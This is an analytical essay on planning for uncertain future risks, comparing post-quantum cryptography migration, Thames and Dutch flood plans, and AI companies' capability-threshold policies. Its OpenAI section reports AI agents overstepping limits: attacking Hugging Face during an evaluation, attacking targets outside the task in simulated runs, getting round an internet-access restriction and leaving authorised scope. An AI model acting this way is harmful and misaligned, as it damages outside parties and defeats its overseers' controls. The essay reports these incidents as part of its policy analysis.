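This comparison depends on the date distribution. The planners need it to find the 15 percent and the median, and the third planner also needs it to find how many arrivals fall soon after year 4. In the example, 35 percent of arrivals come between years 4 and 10. If they are spread evenly, nearly 9 percent of all arrivals come between years 4 and 5.5. In that case, waiting for even a flawless signal would be worse than starting now if the signal could not appear in the first 18 months. Without probabilities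 for arrival dates, a planner cannot tell whether waiting is safe, even after listing the pathways and choosing good indicators.

### The price of false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that the trigger never fires without cause. A planner who responds to a false alarm may prepare too early, let the work go out of date and have to repeat some of it. If this adds 3 to the expected cost of waiting, the trigger has to work in 80 percent of futures instead of 77. If it adds 8, the required share reaches its ceiling of 85 percent, and waiting can never beat starting now.

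False alarms also make people less willing to respond. Suppose the signal comes early enough in 83 percent of futures, but a board that remembers earlier false alarms ignores one signal in ten. The planner is then ready in only about 75 percent of futures and would have done better to start preparing immediately.

A stricter trigger causes fewer false alarms, but it also fires later and misses more. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of being ready is worth 1, so a more sensitive trigger that adds five points is worthwhile if it adds less than 5 to the cost of false alarms. If being unprepared cost 1,000, those five points would be worth 50, and the planner should accept many more false alarms. Planners can ease this trade-off by preparing in stages, each with its own trigger, as some flood planners do.

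### Quantum computers and encryption

Computers that communicate over the internet usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets them agree on a secret key without prior contact and check each other's identity through digital signatures. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, and provides similar security with much shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

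Nobody has publicly built a quantum computer large enough to do this. Such a machine would break the public-key step, but not all encryption. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best-known quantum attack on AES-256, a standard cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key, would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the public-key step with methods that run on ordinary computers and that, as far as anyone knows, quantum computers cannot break. NIST, the American standards agency, released its first standards for such methods in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*.

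Replacing the old methods everywhere takes years, because organisations first have to find out where they use them. The White House budget office has given American agencies a schedule that starts with planning in 2026 and ends with full migration in 2035. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that agencies have about four and a half years for the most important systems.

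### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for when to begin. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration takes and z the number of years until the machine exists. An organisation should act now if

x + y > z.

If the organisation starts today, it sends its last message under the old encryption in year y, and that message must stay secret until year x + y. A machine that arrives before then can expose it. The ordinary lead-time condition compares only y with z. Mosca's version adds x because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once the machine exists.

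Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for ten years, migration takes five years and the machine arrives in year 12. Ten plus five is more than 12, so the hospital should begin at once. Even then, the records it sends between year 2 and year 5 will still be confidential in year 12, when anyone who has copied them can read them. If the hospital instead waits until the machine exists, it will finish migrating in year 17 and expose 15 years of records, from year 2 to year 17, rather than three.

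A trigger set on the machine's arrival therefore cannot protect recorded data, because the attacker already has copies that new encryption cannot protect. An earlier trigger helps, but five years' warning, enough for the whole migration, would still leave ten years of the hospital's records exposed. Protecting all of them would require 15 years' warning, the full x + y.

Signatures differ from encryption because a forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery. For signatures, x is therefore zero and the ordinary lead-time condition applies. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* also treats encryption as at risk today and signatures as at risk only once the machine exists. An organisation could in principle wait for a trigger before migrating its signatures if the warning period were longer than the migration.

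### Asking experts for the date

The best-known source for the value of z in the inequality is an annual survey from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that somebody would build a quantum computer that could, in a day, break RSA with 2,048-bit keys (RSA-2048). The average answer was 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. These averages are ranges because respondents chose from broad bands of probability, such as the middle band of 30 to 70 percent, and their answers can be read pessimistically or optimistically.

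An organisation can use this distribution instead of a single value of z. If x + y is ten years, the chance that it is already too late to protect everything is 28 to 49 percent. If x + y is 15 years, the chance is more than 50 percent.

The experts behind these averages disagreed widely. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 put the ten-year chance no higher than 5 percent and six put it above 70 percent. The optimistic average had risen 15 points from 34 percent the year before. Ivezic, a security consultant, warns that two or three people changing their answers could produce a striking shift in so small a group. But if three people each raised their estimates by 40 points, the average would rise by less than five, so this can explain only part of the increase. The change in membership may matter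 more, since the panel shrank from 32 people to 26. The panel also included nobody based in China, which the respondents considered the most likely challenger to North America.

Other forecasters give later dates. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, puts the chance of such a machine at about one in six by 2035, 30 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Mosca also co-founded evolutionQ, a post-quantum security company that helped to produce the survey, so he has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously. But an organisation whose secrets must last until 2040 can make the same decision under either forecast, unless it is willing to accept a 30 percent risk of losing them.

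### Tracking the machine and the attack

Pathway-and-friction analysis of the same question tracks how large a machine the attack requires and how close engineers are to building it. Quantum computers store information in qubits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one logical qubit that makes far fewer. This works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, and the number of physical qubits required depends heavily on how far below the threshold that rate is.

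In the surface code, the best-understood method of error correction, a logical qubit of distance d (a measure of its size) uses about 2(d + 1)² physical qubits. Each time d rises by 2, the logical error rate falls by a roughly constant factor. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, that factor is about 2, and a trillionfold improvement takes 40 steps. At a tenth of the threshold, the factor is about 10, and the same improvement takes 12 steps. If both machines start from a distance of 3, the first needs about 14,000 physical qubits per logical qubit and the second about 1,600. A fivefold reduction in physical errors thus makes the machine about nine times smaller. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, report that experiments with atoms have already operated at half the threshold, and they see a way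 to reach a tenth.

Better attacks also reduce the number of qubits needed to break encryption. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, assuming a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours and makes one error in a thousand operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) kept those assumptions and lowered the estimate to under one million, although the attack would take most of a week instead of 8 hours.

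He did this partly with a new way of doing the arithmetic, which reduced the number of logical qubits to about 1,400. Most of these sit idle at any moment, and a newer error-correction scheme stores an idle one in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. Without this scheme, the total would have been about 2.1 million physical qubits instead of 0.9 million, which he rounded up to a million. He also found a way to use fewer resources to prepare the special quantum states that some operations consume.

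Gidney could see no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. In 2026 several groups changed them. The Pinnacle design would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits. Cain and colleagues, at Caltech and the company Oratomic, proposed using atoms that lasers can move, which allows more compact error correction. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave a figure of about 23,000 qubits for RSA-2048. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues kept hardware assumptions close to Gidney's but studied attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves, which many cryptocurrencies use.

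| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links to neighbours only |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same grid |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten links per qubit, not all in one plane |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
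| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | About 3 days | Cat qubits |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Flat grid, links to neighbours only |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms |

The designs that need the fewest qubits are not necessarily the nearest threats. Babbush and colleagues point out that nobody has demonstrated the connections Pinnacle needs in superconducting hardware, and they think half a million simpler qubits may well be easier to build. The cat-qubit figure doubles to about 45,000 in a less favourable case. The smallest designs that Cain and colleagues consider for RSA-2048 use 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but the attack would take roughly a hundred times longer than on elliptic curves, which suggests years at best. According to *Quantum Horizon*, today's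 largest machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits.

### Why a hardware trigger could come too late

In 2019 a planner might have set a trigger at one million physical qubits, a twentieth of the number then thought necessary for the attack. If machines doubled in size every year, the trigger would have given more than four years' warning. Gidney's 2025 paper showed that a machine of that size could carry out the attack if its error rate were low enough, so the same trigger would now give no warning, even without any change in the hardware.

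Waiting until a quantum computer breaks a small key may not leave enough time to prepare. Researchers have proposed a series of elliptic-curve problems, from 6 bits up to the 256 bits in real use, so that the public can track quantum computers' progress. Babbush and colleagues think this "may fail to provide a reliable early warning". Their attack needs about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the key, or about 144 for a 32-bit key and 1,150 for a 256-bit key. If the number of qubits doubled every year, that eightfold increase would take three years, but American agencies have allowed four and a half years for their most important systems. The gap could be much shorter, because progress in quantum computing often comes in jumps when engineers solve a scaling problem. If they solved all such problems before anyone broke a 32-bit key, someone might break a 256-bit key soon after.

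There may also be no public demonstration. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, withheld the details of their own attack and published a cryptographic proof that lets others check how much computing it requires. They expect companies to become more secretive as they get closer to a working machine. Most of the 22 experts who commented on covert research in the Global Risk Institute's survey thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. An intelligence service that could read its rivals' messages would have good reason to keep that secret.

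### What each method contributed

Ivezic prefers tracking to surveys, and the events of early 2026 support part of his argument. The surveyed experts had Gidney's 2025 paper when they answered, and some regarded it as potentially transformative. They did not have the Pinnacle design or the papers by Babbush, Cain and their colleagues, which appeared within weeks of the survey's publication. Ivezic is not neutral, because he has built a tracking tool, but these dates are easy to check. He also objects that the survey asks only about RSA-2048, although a smaller machine should be able to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Shaw, an analyst at the research firm GQI, likewise calls the focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided".

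Tracking produces a date only if the planner also forecasts how fast machines will grow. From 1,000 qubits, a machine that doubles in size every year reaches 20 million after about 14 years, one million after about ten and 100,000 after less than seven. If it doubles every two years, those times double. The better attacks moved the date by several years, but an error in the growth rate could move it by more. The survey's respondents had to assume some growth rate, even if they did not write it down.

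Tracking can help Bitcoin owners choose a defence because it can separate pathways that the survey combines into a single date. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a superconducting quantum computer could break a Bitcoin key in about nine minutes if it did half the calculation in advance. The Bitcoin network takes about ten minutes on average to confirm a payment, so a thief could sometimes steal the money before then. Machines made of atoms or ions run about a hundred to a thousand times slower, so the first ones would probably threaten only coins whose public keys have been visible for a long time. Owners can protect themselves for a while by keeping their public keys hidden if the slower machines come first, but they need new cryptography if the superconducting ones do.

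### The new deadlines and what moved them

In 2022 the United States aimed to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035. The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), brought that date forward for the most important systems. It also requires a proposed rule that would make many government contractors comply by the end of 2030. The European Union has set 2030 as the deadline for critical infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*. Google's own deadline is 2029, and its cloud business has the same target, according to Gonzales's *Google Cloud's 2029 Quantum-Security Roadmap* (2026).

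| Organisation | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key agreement in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
| European Union | Critical infrastructure | End of 2030 |
| Canadian government | High-priority systems | End of 2031 |

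Google attributes its date to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of what an attack would take, all of which a tracker follows. EFF, a digital-rights group, credits two new papers. A White House fact sheet quoted by Cybersecurity Dive gives a vaguer reason, "the accelerating quantum industry". The order itself cites the risk that adversaries are collecting data now to decrypt later.

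The American date also moved because earlier migration had become practical. FedScoop points out that the government set its 2035 goal two years before NIST had finished any standards. Waiting was useful in that period. SIKE was still a candidate for standardisation in 2022 when two Belgian researchers broke it in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. An organisation that had already switched to SIKE alone would have had to switch again and been less protected in the meantime. With standards in place, an organisation learns less by waiting. If it still distrusts the new methods, it can combine an old and a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

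None of these deadlines requires confidence that the machine will arrive early. Gidney supported NIST's draft plan to discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, although he did not expect a machine large enough to break them by 2030. He wrote that he preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

The order in which organisations replace their systems can show how soon they think the machine might come. The American schedule puts key agreement before signatures, which fits the threat to recorded data. Google now gives priority to signatures and other ways of proving identity. That makes sense if the machine might arrive soon after the migration is finished, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, infers that Google is worried about a machine as early as 2030. But Google has already added post-quantum protection to Chrome, so part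 of the change may reflect what it has left to do.

Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late. Way too late", because adversaries are already recording data. If an agency sends a message under the old encryption at the end of 2030 and it must stay secret for ten years, the encryption has to hold until the end of 2040. Mosca and Piani's experts put the chance of a machine that can break it by around then at 51 to 70 percent, and *Quantum Horizon* puts it near 30 percent. Either figure is a reason to move long-lived secrets first, well before the deadline. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST published guidance in October 2026 on how agencies can prioritize their most sensitive systems.

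## Adaptive plans for flood defence and AI safety

A fixed deadline suits encryption because a warning might come too late or stay secret. Sea level, by contrast, rises slowly and anyone can measure it, so flood planners can tie their measures to its height instead of to dates. AI companies have tried to tie theirs to their models' abilities, and events in 2026 tested two companies' thresholds.

### Working back from the point of failure

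*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to build an adaptive plan in ten steps. Planners first define success precisely enough to know when they have missed it. They work out what would happen under several scenarios if policy stayed the same, and list measures that might close the gaps. For each measure, they look for the tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the objective. A dyke of a given height becomes inadequate at a certain sea level, whatever the year. The year the sea reaches that level is the dyke's "sell-by date". It depends on the scenario, and a rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

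Next, the planners ask which measures could take over at each tipping point. They drop sequences that make no sense, such as starting with the largest project when a cheap one would last for decades. They can draw the remaining sequences like a metro map, with a line for each measure, a terminus at its tipping point and transfer stations to its successors. They choose a few preferred routes from this map and decide what to do now, including any steps needed to keep later routes open. Finally, they set triggers, carry out the first measures and monitor.

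A trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time. For a dyke, that means

trigger level = tipping level − (yearly rise × lead time).

Suppose the dyke becomes inadequate after 600 millimetres of sea-level rise and takes 20 years to replace. The trigger for starting the replacement should be set at 500 millimetres if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, but at 400 if it rises by 10. Planners therefore need to forecast how fast the sea will rise, even though they do not have to name the year in which the dyke will fail.

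Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that is dammed off from the sea and supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry summers. They defined success as no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages no more than once in ten years. The table gives some of the measures for water supply.

| Measure | Estimated sell-by date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan, with flexible water levels | 2030–2040 | Minor or none |
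| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | Minor or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Small |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring and adapt structures | 2070–2090 | Small |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring and adapt structures | After 2100 | Moderate |

The Dutch government would not need to raise the lake substantially before about 2080, so it can put off that expense. But it would have to restrict building along the shore now to keep that option. When old sluices need repair, engineers can rebuild them to cope with a higher lake. People who trust government control, people who put nature first and people who prefer markets would choose different routes across the map, but all of them could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

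The dates in the table are rough estimates. No model of the delta was fast enough to simulate many futures, so Haasnoot and colleagues used expert judgement and older results. They estimated that the current plan would last about 30 years. Newer modelling suggested it would last about 50 if shortages once in ten years were acceptable, because the original pathways turned out to meet a much stricter standard. The choice of target moved the plan's sell-by date by about 20 years. Policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, and then nobody can tell when a measure has failed.

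Some indicators are also too noisy to use as triggers. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a change in climate could go unnoticed for a long time. Sea level, land use and population change more gradually and are easier to interpret.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making starts from a finished plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (Lempert, Groves and colleagues, 2006) describes the procedure. An analyst runs the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and records its regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best available plan would have done. A statistical search then picks out the few assumptions that the bad futures have in common. It might find that a flood plan fails mainly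 when the sea rises by more than a metre and the population also grows quickly. The planners change the plan to deal with that combination and test it again.

People don't have to agree on probabilities before the test begins. The usual objection is that choosing which futures to test implicitly assigns them probabilities. If an analyst reports that a plan succeeds in 80 percent of the runs, most readers will take this as an 80 percent chance of success. Spreading the runs evenly does not help, because the analyst still has to decide which quantities to spread them across.

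A hypothetical technology requires a millionfold rise in effective compute, and preparing for it takes eight years. Effective compute could grow by anything from twofold to twentyfold a year, so the technology could arrive in 4.6 to 19.9 years. If the analyst spreads the runs evenly over the growth factor, the technology arrives before preparations are complete in 80 percent of them. That share falls to 22 percent if the analyst instead spreads the runs evenly over the wait.

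Defenders of the method reply that, instead of reading these shares as probabilities, analysts should first find the futures in which the plan fails and then ask how likely those futures would have to be to change the decision. Two forecasters with estimates of 10 and 40 percent both favoured the same $5 million preparation by this break-even reasoning. A committee can act without settling who is right if all its members' estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point.

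This reply reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. If the estimates fell on both sides of the break-even point, the members would have to argue about likelihood again. Any future the analyst leaves out is also in effect given a probability of zero, and no later step corrects this. In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) regard the two methods as complementary, since robust decision making finds a plan's weak points and adaptive pathways prepare responses to them over time. They also observe that robust decision making leaves the analyst with many choices and little guidance on how to make them.

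Both methods assume that people who have worked through several futures will decide differently. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) tested this in field experiments, where experts judged long-range investments in transport infrastructure before and after working with scenarios. Their support for an investment tended to rise if it did well in the scenario and fall if it did badly. Scenarios did not reliably make the experts less confident, although advocates had hoped they would. But experts who had considered several scenarios leaned towards more flexible investments.

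The shift towards flexibility is encouraging for adaptive planning, although the experiments measured judgements at a workshop, not what anyone later built. The other result is worrying because it means that whoever writes the scenarios can sway the conclusion. Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan, in which detailed stories inflated specialists' probability estimates, support this concern.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

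London relies on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against dangerously high tides, and on walls and embankments along the river. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan to protect the estuary until the end of the century. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

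*Addressing 'deep' uncertainty over long-term climate in major infrastructure projects* (Ranger, Reeder and Lowe, 2013) describes how the planners compared packages of measures by the rise in extreme water levels each could handle, up to about four metres. Improvements to the existing defences would handle smaller rises, and a barrage across the river would handle the largest. If the sea rose faster than expected, the agency could move to a stronger package sooner without redoing the analysis.

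Builders and local councils still need dates, so the agency used projected rates of sea-level rise to turn the thresholds into a timetable. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*, the agency maintains the present defences and reserves land for later ones until 2035, then raises walls and embankments until 2050. In about 2040 it decides what should follow the present barrier.

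The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. The first check, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014. This was slightly faster than the plan had projected, but the average over 70 years was slower. Planners might have brought the whole timetable forward if they had looked only at the short record, or relaxed it if they had looked only at the long one. The agency's statistical projection suggested that the sea was unlikely to rise much faster than the plan had projected.

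For the ten-year review, the agency looked at ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, people and property. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reported that sea levels in the estuary were rising faster than ever before. The agency then revised the timetable.

| Milestone | 2012 plan | After the ten-year review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
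| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will follow the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Replace the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

In its press release, the Environment Agency attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) gives a more precise account, in which the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had anticipated. That gave no reason to replace the barrier before 2070, but the agency was closing the barrier more often, which suggested that work upstream would be needed earlier.

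The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the barrier less reliable. They also harm water quality upstream and delay ships. With higher walls upstream, the agency can let more high tides through and close the gates less often. Sea level alone would not have changed the deadline for raising those walls, so it was useful to monitor how heavily the defences were used as well as the threat itself.

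The decision about the barrier's successor moved for a different reason, since the barrier's replacement date stayed the same. Deciding in 2040 instead of 2050 allows 30 years for the work instead of 20, but the Environment Agency will have ten fewer years of measurements to base the decision on. It has limited that loss by keeping every option open until 2040, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

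This is a good record for a plan's first decade, but following the plan has been easy so far. Moving a deadline from 2065 to 2050 cost very little in 2023. The harder test will come when a reading requires a government to pay for a new barrier. Even then, following a single plan cannot prove that the planning method works, because there is no rival plan to compare it with, a point Haasnoot and colleagues make by quoting earlier researchers.

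### Thresholds for AI models

Several AI companies have similar plans that depend on a model's abilities instead of the water level. Each company names dangerous abilities and says which safeguards it will need once a model has them, whenever that happens. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training significant help in making biological or chemical weapons.

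In the original policy, Anthropic also said it would temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The weapons threshold did lead to action in May 2025, when Anthropic put its third level of safeguards (ASL-3) in place for relevant models, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a strong case that its models were below the threshold, though it had not shown that they had crossed it. Such a rule is easier to apply than one that requires proof of danger, because an inconclusive test result is enough to trigger it.

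In the same month, Anthropic also narrowed the requirement so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risk. That may be right, but it is awkward for a company to narrow a safeguard in the month it falls due.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

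Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the accompanying announcement. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the passes were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but found that politicians had become more interested in competition and growth. One company might be unable to provide some of the higher-level safeguards alone. For example, the highest security standard in a RAND report would probably require help from national security agencies. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a press statement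 in which the company more bluntly cited "heightened competition".

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside summary, confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but stresses that it did not lower any existing safeguard. The new policy still includes two promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other applies if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. The first promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic is therefore bound mainly when a delay would do the least harm to its competitive position. This follows from its argument about rivals, but it also makes the first promise depend on Anthropic's estimate of its lead, as well as on what its model can do.

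Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision, specifically if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic commented on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

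That last conclusion goes too far, since the policy did produce the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also deserves some credit for rewriting the policy openly instead of defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. But competition was the most predictable pressure on the pledge. Anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that pausing alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and a pledge that ends when rivals don't pause gives outsiders little to rely on.

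The remaining thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, five of them from the first seven months of 2026. The February version set the threshold for automated research at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

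Suppose AI triples the pace of research while a chip shortage cuts it to a third. Progress continues at its old speed, so the model is below the threshold. If the shortage then ends, the pace could triple with almost no warning. A planner who wants more notice should also track how much of the research AI does, even when the overall trend looks normal.

### A delay without a pledge

Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional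 employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*) and has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy earlier that month, but this source is an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, which is weak evidence for so important a step.

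A six-week delay matters if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, since it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The post still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock-market listing in October. A company can face legal action for making a false statement in such documents, which made the claim more credible than the safety policy could.

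Anthropic has also begun an experiment that combines a trigger with a fixed waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what falls under the exemption.

### OpenAI and the "Critical" level

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

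OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and reports from Reuters and the Associated Press give the sequence of events that tested this rule. Hugging Face, in the second row, is a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attack Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical, and pauses internal work on it that lacks stronger controls |
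| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The largest run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI classes Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a restricted release |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

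The threshold changed how OpenAI released Astra but delayed it only briefly, since less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with its biology threshold, and this was 25 days earlier than if it had waited for a firm classification. It is hard to know how much of this the threshold caused, because the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a strong reason to tighten its controls.

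Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the restrictions matter. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber filters off attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent.

OpenAI paused training in September after one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both decisions responded to the models' behaviour more than to the Critical threshold, which is a judgement about what a model could do. Similarly, the Thames planners learned something from the number of closures that they had not learned from sea level. A plan for AI probably needs triggers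 for misbehaviour as well as for ability.

### A calendar deadline that also slipped

Fixed dates can also be revised. Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were to meet strict duties from 2 August 2026. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, was a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The law moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

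A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The European Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once the standards and other support were available, with the new dates as the latest start. This would have combined a trigger with a deadline. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but these may slip again if the standards are late.

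The EU had to publish a proposal and win the agreement of its Parliament and member governments, which took about eight months. Anthropic needed only its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The EU still postponed the original date, but its process gave opponents time to object and left a public record of who had voted for the delay.

### What makes a trigger hold

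Adaptive plans are meant to be revised, so changing a threshold does not always break a promise. The Thames planners moved their dates because the barrier was closing more often. Anthropic moved its threshold for automated research partly because the old wording did not capture the danger it had in mind, but it dropped the pause because pausing without its rivals would have put it at too great a disadvantage. Outsiders can judge such changes more easily if the plan lists in advance which kinds of evidence would justify them.

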